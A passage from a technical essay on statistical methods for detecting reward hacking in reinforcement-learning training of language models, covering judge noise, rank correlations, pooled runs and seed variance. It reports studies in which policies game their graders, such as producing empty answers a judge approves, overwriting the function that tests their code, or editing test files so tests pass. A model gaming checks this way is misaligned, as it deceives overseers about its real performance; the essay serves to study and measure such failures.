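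The clustering of failures on certain prompts is also consistent with chance. Abahana reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had repeated reward-hacking transitions and the worst prompt had five. If 127 cases were spread at random over 64 prompts, about 38 prompts would have two or more, and about one would have six or more.

### High scores tend to fall

Abahana also trained models to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each transition. The best, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.821, so it ranked a future hacking case above a randomly chosen other case 82% of the time. Its strongest predictor was a high earlier score from Claude (standardized coefficient +0.959). The coefficient for the earlier training reward was −0.432, so a low reward also predicted hacking.

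Regression to the mean would produce both of these signs. An unusually high score for a response is usually due partly to luck, which is unlikely to repeat at the next checkpoint. *Regression toward the mean*, a paper on medical statistics, warns that such changes are "likely to be interpreted as a real drift". Abahana's definition of reward hacking requires Claude's score to fall and the training reward to rise. The fall is more likely after a lucky high score from Claude, and the rise is more likely after an unlucky low training reward.

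Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints and a constant average and spread. If Claude's score for a prompt starts one standard deviation above average, its expected next value is half a standard deviation above average, and it has a 72% chance of falling. A training reward that starts one standard deviation below average has the same chance of rising. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the probabilities are as follows.

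| Claude's earlier score | Earlier training reward | Chance of "reward hacking" |
|---|---|---|
| High by one standard deviation | Low by one standard deviation | 52% |
| Average | Average | 25% |
| Low by one standard deviation | High by one standard deviation | 8% |

A model given only these two earlier scores would reach an AUC of about 0.71, even though the policy isn't changing. Abahana's model could do better partly by identifying the reference models, which make up over a quarter of the data and never receive the label. It could also rule out the label for responses that scored 1, the bottom of the scale, because their scores can't fall.

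GPT-4o-mini's earlier score had a small negative coefficient (−0.158), which also fits. If Claude gave a response a 7 and GPT-4o-mini also rated it highly, the 7 probably reflects quality more than luck, so Claude's next score is less likely to drop. Abahana warns against reading the coefficients as causes and says the model is suited to choosing cases for review rather than certifying a policy.

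In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing two versions of Llama on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Among questions the older version rarely got right, 163 improved reliably and none got reliably worse. Among those it nearly always got right, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this partly to regression to the mean. But performance fell in physics for the newer Llama and in law for a newer Qwen model, and regression to the mean would not concentrate losses in a particular subject.

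To check whether an early-warning model has learned more than this, a team can have the judge grade each earlier response twice, using one score as a predictor and the other as the baseline for measuring the change. Luck in the predictor score then no longer makes a measured fall more likely. If the team grades a second response from the earlier checkpoint instead of regrading the first, this also removes the effect of luck in the response.

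### Cases that look real

Some of the score drops in Abahana's examples are too large to dismiss as judge noise. Asked about tax software, one policy first named the real products H&R Block and TurboTax. At the next checkpoint it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The training reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while Claude's score fell from 6 to 2 and GPT-4o-mini's from 7 to 4. In two other examples, about a complaint of bias at work, Claude's score fell by 5 points in one and 4 in the other, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 1 and 2.

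These responses did get worse, but it's less clear that optimization was the cause, because a small policy will sometimes write a good answer and sometimes a bad one. The table of counts includes 122 cases in which Claude's score rose while the reward fell, and some of those changes may be just as large. To attribute the tax answer to training, one would have to sample many responses to the prompt at both checkpoints and find that invented products had become more common.

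Abahana also tested other tolerances and found that 86 of the 127 hacking cases remain with a minimum change of 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Claude's scores rarely changed by less than a whole point. The number of prompt-level cases in which the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions stayed at 75 for every tolerance up to 0.1. The 41 hacking cases that dropped out must therefore have done so almost entirely because the training reward changed too little. The tax example would drop out, since its reward rose by only 0.177, but a case in which Claude's score fell from 5 to 4 could remain.

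Raising the tolerance to 0.1 points doesn't favor the reward hacking label over its opposite. It leaves 105 cases labeled reward hacking and 101 in which the reward fell and Claude's score rose. The scores moved in opposite directions 206 times and in the same direction 151 times, a more uneven split than before. The reward model and Claude probably prefer different responses, but they seem to differ about as much in each direction.

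Abahana's most general argument, that averages can hide local failures, is right. If a policy gets 10 points worse on a tenth of prompts and slightly better on the rest, the average won't show it. Cacioli's newer Llama was only 1.6 points more accurate overall, even though its results on about a fifth of the questions got reliably better or worse. In 3 of Abahana's 12 settings, no checkpoint average met the definition of reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. But noise would produce this too, since among 64 prompts a few will nearly always meet the definition by luck.

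Abahana acknowledges most of its limitations. It uses small policies and 64 prompts, with one grade per judge, no repeated training runs and no human ratings.

### Counting against a measured chance rate

A better version of this diagnostic would start with a tolerance based on the judge's noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score the same responses 50 times each and found a standard deviation of about 0.60 points on a ten-point scale. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 0.60 × √2, or about 0.85, which gives a 95% tolerance of about 1.7 points. The diagnostic would therefore count a fall of two points but not one. Averaging four gradings at each checkpoint halves the tolerance to about 0.8 points.

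These figures may not apply to another judge. Nearly all the responses in that study were strong, and neither judge was Claude. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement over five runs for each of 12 judge models at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. A team therefore has to measure noise with the same judge, instructions and temperature that it uses for the checkpoints. Repeated grading also doesn't remove a judge's bias. The essay judges' scores varied little between repeats but were wrong in a direction specific to each judge.

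A single tolerance can be too low for some prompts and too high for others. Cacioli sampled ten answers per question from each model and, for the Llama pair, called a change reliable if the share of correct answers moved by more than 0.167. For a question that both versions get right half the time, the difference between two sets of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.22, so it will often exceed that threshold by chance. Even by this lenient standard, when Cacioli compared one answer per version, 83 of the 329 apparent changes were within the noise, and the comparison missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

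A team can measure the chance rate directly by sampling two sets of responses from the same checkpoint, grading both, and applying the "reward hacking" label as if the sets came from different checkpoints. Any prompt that gets the label in this comparison gets it by chance. Suppose that 40 of 300 prompts get the label between steps 100 and 400, while 31 get it between two sets from step 100. The excess is 9 prompts, or 3 percentage points. The team should repeat the measurement at step 400, because a policy whose answers have become more variable will produce more false cases.

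Sampling the same checkpoint twice doesn't show how many "reward up, judge down" labels would appear if training changed the policy without exploiting anything. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) offers one way to estimate this. The study counted how often an image classifier forgot examples it had learned, then applied shuffled versions of the same updates to a copy. The copy forgot any given example at most twice, which gave a baseline for forgetting by chance. A comparable control for a language model would shuffle the rewards among the responses to each prompt, so that the policy changes without learning what the training judge scores highly.

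If the training reward rises on many prompts but not all, the other prompts can serve as a comparison. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for models that answer questions about images. It reports how often an evaluation judge labels the trained policy's responses as hacking, both among all responses and among those with a higher training reward than the starting model's. If reward gains had nothing to do with hacking, the two rates would be equal, but the second was higher in several settings. In a similar calculation on Abahana's counts, Claude's score fell in 56% of the cases where the reward rose and in 50% of all cases where both scores moved. The comparison is not very informative when the reward rises on nearly every prompt, because the two groups are then almost the same.

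Finally, the excess needs a confidence interval, which the team can get by bootstrapping whole prompts, keeping each prompt's transitions together. Abahana's published counts don't allow this, but they do allow a rough interval if we treat the transitions as independent and use the rate of cases where the reward fell and Claude's score rose as the chance rate. For aggressive PPO, the excess is 37 − 30 = 7 cases in 256, or 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3.5 to +9.0. The data are therefore compatible with both no hacking and a substantial amount.

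## Rank correlation between the two scores across checkpoints

A team can also check whether the two judges' average scores put the checkpoints in the same order. This works even when the scores are on scales that can't be subtracted from each other. For example, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives checkpoints Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, and fits each training judge's ratings separately. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the evaluation judge's fell from 803 to 502, so the judges put these two checkpoints in opposite order. The researchers call this a divergence and don't claim to know its cause.

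*Spearman's coefficient*, which came up earlier, replaces each score by its rank. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of checkpoint $i$, and $n$ is the number of checkpoints. *Kendall's coefficient* looks at every pair of checkpoints instead. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both scores and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, it is

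$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Kendall's also runs from −1 to 1 and is easier to interpret, because $(1-\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs that the judges order differently.

Researchers use these coefficients for three different comparisons, which are easy to confuse.

| What the judges rank | What a high correlation means |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | The two average scores rise and fall together during training |
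| Responses from one checkpoint | The judges prefer the same responses |
| Different models | The judges would choose the same model |

A high rank correlation within each checkpoint doesn't guarantee a high one across checkpoints. Two judges could rank a policy's responses identically at every checkpoint while their average scores moved in opposite directions, because the correlation within a checkpoint doesn't depend on the averages.

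### A rise and a fall that nearly cancel

In this invented run, the training reward rises at every checkpoint, while the evaluation score rises and then falls. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of training reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank of evaluation score | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
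| Squared difference | 0 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 36 | 64 |

The squared rank differences add up to 184, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 1104/990, or about −0.12. Kendall's is −0.16, with 19 pairs of checkpoints in the same order on both scores and 26 in opposite orders. But Spearman's coefficient is +1 for the first five checkpoints and −1 for the last six.

An evaluation score that changed at random could also give a coefficient of −0.12. The coefficient also doesn't show how large the changes are, so the fall after checkpoint 5 might be 8 points or 0.08. Even a coefficient of +1 is compatible with Goodhart drift, since the checkpoints can have the same order on both scores when the training reward rises by 30 points and the evaluation score rises by 1.

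The training reward rises at every checkpoint, so its ranks are just the checkpoint numbers. Replacing it with any other judge's score that rose throughout would give the same −0.12. The coefficient therefore only measures whether the evaluation score tended to rise over time.

A strongly positive rank correlation can hide a divergence between the two scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on GPT-4o-mini's scores for medical answers, the training reward kept climbing, but the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Over the ten checkpoints with published panel scores, the Spearman correlation between step and panel score is about +0.68. If the training reward rose between each of these checkpoints, that is also the correlation between the two scores. This is one of the clearest published divergences between rubric judges, but the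 coefficient is strongly positive because most of the improvement in the panel's score came early.

Calculating the coefficient only from the peak onwards makes a decline look less likely to be chance than it is. In the invented run, this gives −1 over six checkpoints. If the order of the scores were random, six checkpoints chosen in advance would be in perfectly falling order once in 720 times. A window that starts at the peak has its highest score first by construction, so only the other five need to fall in order, which happens once in 120 times. The difference matters more when the peak comes late. If it came at checkpoint 8, the last three would give −1 by chance half the time, not one time in six. A team can avoid this by choosing which checkpoints to test before the run, such as the second half.

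### Few checkpoints, and fewer independent ones

To be significant at the 5% level, Spearman's coefficient has to be at least about 0.45 in absolute value with 20 checkpoints, about 0.65 with ten, and about 0.89 with six. With five, only a perfect +1 or −1 is significant.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the results of five training configurations on a small model and a large one, and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80. The researchers take this as good consistency. Only one neighbouring pair is out of order, but with five points, random orders would give correlations at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time.

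These thresholds assume that the points are independent, but checkpoints are not. The policy at step 120 is the policy at step 100 after 20 more updates, so its scores are usually similar. If neighbouring values have a correlation of $a$ in one score and $b$ in the other, and this dependence fades steadily with distance, the number of independent checkpoints that would be equally informative is roughly

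$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}.$$

With 30 checkpoints and $a = b = 0.8$, the effective sample size is about 7. Saving checkpoints more often raises $n$, but it also raises $a$ and $b$, so it adds little.

A trend causes a similar problem. Suppose two unrelated scores each rise by 10 points in a straight line over ten checkpoints, with independent fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 1 point. Their Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of the ranks, will be about 0.91. Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. About three quarters of the pairs showed a significant relation under the usual test.

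One remedy is to correlate the changes in the two scores from one checkpoint to the next. This measures whether the evaluation score rose most when the training reward rose most, and a straight-line trend does not affect it. Another is *block resampling*, a bootstrap that draws stretches of neighbouring checkpoints to preserve most of the dependence within each stretch. This method requires removing any trend first, and it needs many blocks. Ten checkpoints in blocks of three give only about three blocks, too few for a useful interval.

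### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues report a high correlation of this kind for the *self-internalization gap*, which compares the policy's behaviour with and without the rubric in its instructions. This measure needs no evaluation judge.

For each of 300 prompts, they put the rubric in the instructions and sampled ten responses. They then had the same policy calculate the log-probability of each response twice, once with the rubric and once with the prompt alone, and averaged it over the response's tokens. The measure is

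$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}})$$

over all the responses. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. It approaches zero as the policy, given only the prompt, becomes more likely to write what it would write with the rubric.

In each of their four main runs, $\Delta$ had a Pearson correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score across checkpoints. They also checked that a decline in the rubric-guided answers wasn't driving $\Delta$ toward zero. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout.

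The rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 are less impressive than they look because the two scores share trends across checkpoints. The published scores let us compare runs that can't have influenced each other.

| Two series at the same ten steps | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Panel's score, medical run with weak judge; panel's score, science run with weak judge | 0.95 |
| Panel's score, medical run with weak judge; HealthBench score, medical run with strong judge | 0.96 |

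The first row compares two policies answering different questions. The second row compares a policy that stopped improving around step 250 with one that kept improving until about step 350 and then held its gains. All these series rise quickly and then flatten, which is enough to produce correlations as high as those for $\Delta$.

Correlating the changes doesn't fully solve this. For the second row, the correlation between changes is still 0.84, because both policies improved by less and less as training went on. Over the second half of the checkpoints, from step 250, the correlation between the scores themselves is about −0.2. It would therefore be more informative to know how well $\Delta$ tracks the panel's score in the second half of a run, or whether it tracks the panel's score for its own run better than for another run.

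The shapes of the curves are better evidence. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked partway through training in both subjects and then levelled off or reversed, while with the strong judge it kept approaching zero until the end. A general tendency to improve quickly and then slow down wouldn't explain that difference. Response length alone doesn't explain it either, since responses grew more in the weak-judge runs, where $\Delta$ stalled.

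Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the steps at which the curves peaked. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs, and the 95% bootstrap intervals for the two peaks overlapped. The training reward peaked at the final checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. When they repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies, $\Delta$ and the panel's score both peaked at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy, and $\Delta$ peaked 75 steps before the panel's score for the 32-billion-parameter one.

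Overlapping intervals don't show that two peaks coincide, because imprecise estimates have wide intervals that overlap easily. The panel's curve is also nearly flat at the top. In the main medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score was 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350, so a tiny change in score could move the peak by 100 steps. A more direct check would draw the same prompts for both measures in each bootstrap repetition and record the number of steps between the peaks.

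When choosing where to stop training, the exact step matters less than the quality lost by stopping there. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. $\Delta$ is therefore a promising stopping signal that takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the policy is exploiting the training judge. It also inherits any flaws in the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, $\Delta$ kept improving, but leading models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers on more than three quarters of prompts.

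### When all the responses are alike

The correlation across responses at one checkpoint doesn't depend on trends, and even 300 responses give far more data points than most runs have checkpoints. This correlation may fall if the policy starts exploiting the training judge, but it can also fall because the policy has become more consistent.

Suppose each judge's score equals true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the judges is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.80. If training makes the responses more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality is only 4 points, the correlation falls to 16/(16 + 25), or 0.39, even though both judges are as accurate as before.

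The standard deviation of the difference between the judges' scores can help distinguish a narrower range of quality from greater disagreement between the judges. It is about 7 points for both the wider and narrower ranges, because quality cancels in the difference. If it stays the same while the correlation falls, the narrower range is probably responsible. If it grows, the judges disagree more than before.

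For the same reason, a correlation measured on other responses may not hold for the policy's responses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), two reward models used for evaluation had a correlation of 0.925 on a set of reference outputs. Their correlation could be lower on a trained policy's outputs simply because those outputs are more alike.

A correlation over all responses can also miss disagreement about the best ones, which matter most because training favours high scores. *IR$^3$* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking, therefore also reports how many responses two reward functions both place in their top 10%. But if two judges rank 100 responses identically, except that one reverses the other's order for the top ten, Spearman's coefficient is still 0.998 and the top tens still match. A team should therefore also calculate the correlation within the top group.

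### How well judges rank models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of judges as rankers of models. It compares 48 judges' rankings of 63 systems, based on their scores for the systems' answers to 500 prompts, with a ranking based on human votes. Some of the 48 judges were the same model with different instructions. The best judge reached a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking, so it ordered about 8% of the pairs of systems the opposite way.

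GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, reached 0.81 in that test. A judge can therefore rank existing systems well and still be a poor training judge.

Gera and colleagues point out that the distribution of a judge's errors across systems matters as well as their number. A judge that is nearly always right but overrates one system will rank it too high. Most of their judges overrated a model called Athene-70B and often placed it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. When a team ranks checkpoints, errors that increase with training would distort the order in the same way.

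Even a judge that treats all systems alike can rank them in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that treating systems alike is enough to recover the ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. With two levels, a judge's pass rate is $f + Jq$, which rises with quality $q$ if $J$ is positive. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, suppose a judge gives 0 to every response that deserves 1 and is otherwise right. If all of one model's responses deserve 1, its true average is 1, but the judge gives it 0. If 40% of another model's responses deserve 2 and the rest deserve 0, its true average is 0.8, and the judge gives it 0.8. The judge therefore ranks the second model above the first, which is the wrong order.

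More recent results are less encouraging than *JuStRank*'s. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, and each pair also had a human vote. The median Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.67, whereas their preregistered prediction was above 0.8.

| Judge | Kendall correlation with human ranking | Pairs of systems reversed, out of 36 |
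|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, but the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. Han and Kim warn that the votes reflect preference more than correctness, so the table doesn't show that the smaller judges are better. GPT-6 Luna also ran with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance.

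Nine systems is a small sample, as is ten checkpoints. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of ties and agreement as the real ones, but with disagreements placed at random. Every real judge's correlation fell within the range of the simulated judges' correlations, so the correlation alone couldn't distinguish a systematic preference from random error. They found systematic preferences only by comparing how often the judges and the voters favoured each company's systems. Haiku, for example, favoured Google's systems more than the voters did and disfavoured Anthropic's, including its own family.

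Rank correlation also depends on the task and the measure. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, Spearman correlations between model judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or lower. *Omni-Persona* (2026) regraded 11 models with a second judge, and the Spearman correlation between the two judges' rankings was 0.91 on one measure and 0.66 on another.

Checkpoints of a single run are probably harder to rank than different companies' models, because they differ less in quality. Results for nine reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025) show the effect of small differences. When the reward models picked the best of several answers, the results ranged from 48.0 to 53.8, and their Spearman correlation with the models' benchmark scores is about 0.61. When the reward models were used to train policies with reinforcement learning, the results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7,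 and the correlation is about −0.33. With nine points, neither correlation is significant, and the negative sign may be chance.

A similar problem can arise when a judge compares every checkpoint with one fixed model, or *anchor*. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that very strong and very weak anchors produce rankings that agree poorly with human rankings. The untrained policy is a natural anchor for a training run, but if later checkpoints beat it almost every time, their win rates will all be close to 100% and hard to tell apart. An anchor from the middle of the run would probably separate those checkpoints better.

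### Pooling runs can reverse the sign

Combining checkpoints from several runs gives more data points, but differences between the runs can hide what happens within each one. In this invented example, run B starts from a stronger model.

| Run | Training reward at three checkpoints | Evaluation score at the same checkpoints | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 55, 60 | 44, 42, 40 | −1 |
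| B | 70, 75, 80 | 64, 62, 60 | −1 |
| A and B together | All six | All six | +0.54 |

Within each run, the evaluation score falls as the training reward rises, but the pooled correlation is positive because run B scores higher with both judges (*Simpson's paradox*).

Mahmoud and colleagues had the same problem when they pooled prompts. Across all prompts and checkpoints, responses that met more of the rubric seemed to contain no more false claims, or even fewer. Hard prompts had both low rubric scores and many false claims, which hid the change over training. After they subtracted each prompt's average from its values, meeting more of the rubric was positively correlated with making false claims (0.18).

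Subtracting each run's averages from its scores brings the pooled correlation in the invented example back to −1. The six points still come from only two training runs, so they are weak evidence of what a third run would do.

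## Differences between training seeds

Whether a team needs a third run depends on what it wants to claim. It can test whether one particular run drifted by sampling more responses from that run's checkpoints and grading them on more prompts, and a second run would not help. But the claim that training on this judge produces drift also covers runs nobody has trained yet, so each run counts as one observation, whether the team grades it on 30 prompts or 30,000.

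The seed can determine which prompts a run uses, as well as their order and the sampling of responses. In *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate items on a computer screen, every run started from the same checkpoint, but the seed determined which 8,000 prompts each run used.

Treating a difference between two trained policies as a difference between their training methods leads to false alarms. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a run's true final score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team trains once with each method and grades enough prompts to bring the standard error of the difference down to 1 point. If it calls any difference beyond 1.96 points significant, it will declare one method better about half the time. In most of these cases the two policies do differ, but only because of their seeds.

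Studies in this literature often rely on a single training run. Yang and colleagues trained once per condition, so the fall in their evaluation score is evidence only about that run. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), on language models that read time series, also uses one run per configuration and warns that its intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". Gupta and Joshi find that several central results on faulty graders rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

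### Ten runs against the same judge

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) give the clearest picture of how much runs can differ. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with ten different seeds on 500 competition problems from MATH. The training judge was a 30-billion-parameter model that saw the correct answer and replied yes or no. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses. A simple program compared each response with the correct answer, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong responses.

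Five of the ten runs collapsed. The average number of false approvals per run was 655, with a standard deviation of 1,286, but the median was 168. At least one run must therefore have had more than 3,000, while another collapsed run had only 216.

In the run with seed 216, the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, then shortened them, and by step 170 wrote nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that empty outputs had taken over in the collapsed runs by about step 170, but that figure comes from this run alone. If the responses stayed empty to the end, the policy produced more than 5,000 empty responses, and the judge approved only about 200 of them. The number of false approvals is therefore a poor measure of how badly training damaged this policy.

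GRPO probably couldn't repair it either, because four empty responses with the same grade produce no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a run stalled this way is easy to mistake for one that has converged.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also tried a *hardened* judge on both datasets. This judge is the same model after extra training to reject short strings that fool judges. The results for every GSM8K run are below.

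| Seed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals, original judge | 67 | 275 | 36 | 70 | 25 | 5,629 | 144 | 95 | 236 | 77 |
| False approvals, hardened judge | 9 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 32 | 68 | 24 | 67 | 15 | 12 |
| Words per response at the end, original judge | 100 | 40 | 242 | 212 | 142 | 0 | 135 | 125 | 34 | 69 |
| Words per response at the end, hardened judge | 121 | 97 | 185 | 37 | 149 | 0 | 126 | 88 | 47 | 105 |

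At a threshold of 200, three of the ten runs with the original judge count as collapsed. The count would be one at 300 and four at 100, so a team should fix its threshold before it sees the runs. Li and colleagues report that 88% of the original judge's false approvals went to empty responses, but this figure depends heavily on seed 5, which alone accounts for 43% of those approvals across the two datasets.

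The ten runs with the original judge average 665 false approvals, although nine of them had fewer than 300. A t-test finds no significant difference between the two judges' averages (p ≈ 0.28) because the one extreme run greatly inflates the standard deviation. Li and colleagues instead used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and gives p = 0.0006. A randomly chosen run with the original judge has more false approvals than a randomly chosen run with the other judge about 94% of the time.

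Seed 5 ended with empty responses under both judges. The hardened judge approved only 68 wrong responses in that run, so the reward did little to reinforce empty responses. They may have begun as a training instability that the original judge then rewarded. On MATH, two of the ten runs with the hardened judge also ended with very short responses, with fewer than 200 false approvals each.

### Why runs split into two groups

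An exploitable error can split the runs into two groups if the policy rarely produces the trigger but learns it quickly once it does. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.14% chance that the policy produces the trigger, receives the false reward and begins to repeat it. The chance that this doesn't happen in 500 steps is 0.9986⁵⁰⁰, or about 50%. If the trigger then takes 20 steps to spread to nearly every response, at step 500 about half of the runs almost never hack and about half almost always do, with about one run in 70 in between.

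The average hacking rate across such runs is about 50%, with a standard deviation of about 50 points, and hardly any run is near the average. Showing every run and stating how many collapsed is more useful. That count also depends on when training stops. With the same recipe, about 30% of runs would be hacking by step 250 and 75% by step 1,000.

Runs don't diverge over a trigger that appears often, because they all find it early. In one coding environment, the policy, Qwen3-4B, could overwrite the function that tested its programs. Before training, it tried this in about one in 1,100 responses. Each training step used 256 responses, so an attempt appeared every four or five steps, and every run the researchers observed was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. With the 16 responses per step that Li and colleagues used, an attempt would have appeared only about once every 70 steps.

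In the same environment, the researchers also trained three policies with a penalty for hacking, based on a detector that was right 90% of the time. The policies hacked in 15% of evaluation responses on average, but only one of them had learned to hack, so its rate was probably about 45% and the others' close to zero.

### What a handful of runs can show

An interval for a collapse rate excludes the true rates that would make the observed count implausible. When five of ten runs collapse, the interval is 19% to 81%. If the true rate were 19%, five or more of the ten runs would collapse only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, five or fewer would collapse equally rarely.

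When no run collapses, only the upper limit on the collapse rate matters. If the true rate is $p$, the probability that none of five runs collapses is $(1-p)^5$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.45$.

| Runs that collapsed | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 63% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 45% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% to 100% |

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy three times against the original judge, and got 96, 164 and 191 false approvals. None reached 200, but the true collapse rate could be as high as 63%. With another judge, a model built to check answers, all five runs of the small policy collapsed because the judge made up answers for responses that had none. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse, a team needs 14 runs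 if the true rate is 20% and 29 if it is 10%.

Comparing two collapse rates takes even more runs. On MATH, five of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none of ten with the hardened one, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. On GSM8K, the counts were three of ten and none of ten, and the p-value is about 0.21. Li and colleagues quote p-values below 0.001 beside both comparisons, but those come from the rank tests. The rank tests are good evidence that the hardened judge approved fewer wrong responses, but much weaker evidence that it prevents collapse on GSM8K.

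### Two of eight models

These intervals apply only if the count is of runs. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave policies number puzzles as two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test of the solution. A policy could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the test passed anyway. Gupta and Joshi summarize the results as "2 of 8" and "2 of 6", both of which are counts of models.

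Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models from the Qwen and Llama families with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to hack. They then trained the other six on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which happened to be hacks, before reinforcement learning. Two of those six reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. The researchers report no repeats with other seeds.

With one run per model, nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the seed. If each of the eight models hacked in a quarter of its runs, one run of each would produce two hacking models on average. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a model's size, architecture and earlier training determine how prone it is to hacking, and point out that Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after exposure to the examples. They may be right, but a single Llama run isn't enough to establish this.

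Their evidence about the examples is stronger. They trained three small models on example sets of equal size in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the solutions were hacks. In all three models, the version trained on 5% hacks was the slowest to start hacking. If the share of hacks made no difference, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 27. Each combination of model and example set seems to have had only one run, but the comparison was partly replicated across the three models.

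*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation across seeds. Of three reward formulas, the one that rewarded only exact answers did worst with all three seeds when the runs were compared after training for equally long. A formula named in advance would come last all three times by chance with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. The researchers hadn't named one in advance, so they also report 11.1%, the probability that any one of the three formulas would come last every time. When each run is judged at its own last step, the exact-answer formula comes last with only two of the three seeds.

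### How much ordinary scores vary

Some published "seed variance" comes from repeatedly sampling answers from a finished model, with no retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models this way, with 20 seeds each, and found standard deviations in accuracy of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. A team can average out this kind of variation by sampling more answers, without retraining.

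Retraining the same configuration often changes average accuracy very little. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran two configurations three times each, and the standard deviations of average accuracy were 0.9 and 0.2 points. On a single 30-problem test they were 2.0 and 5.1 points, though much of that is probably sampling noise. On programming tasks in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation over three seeds was at most about 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter policies and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter ones. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, scores varied more between seeds than with any change it made to the data or the recipe.

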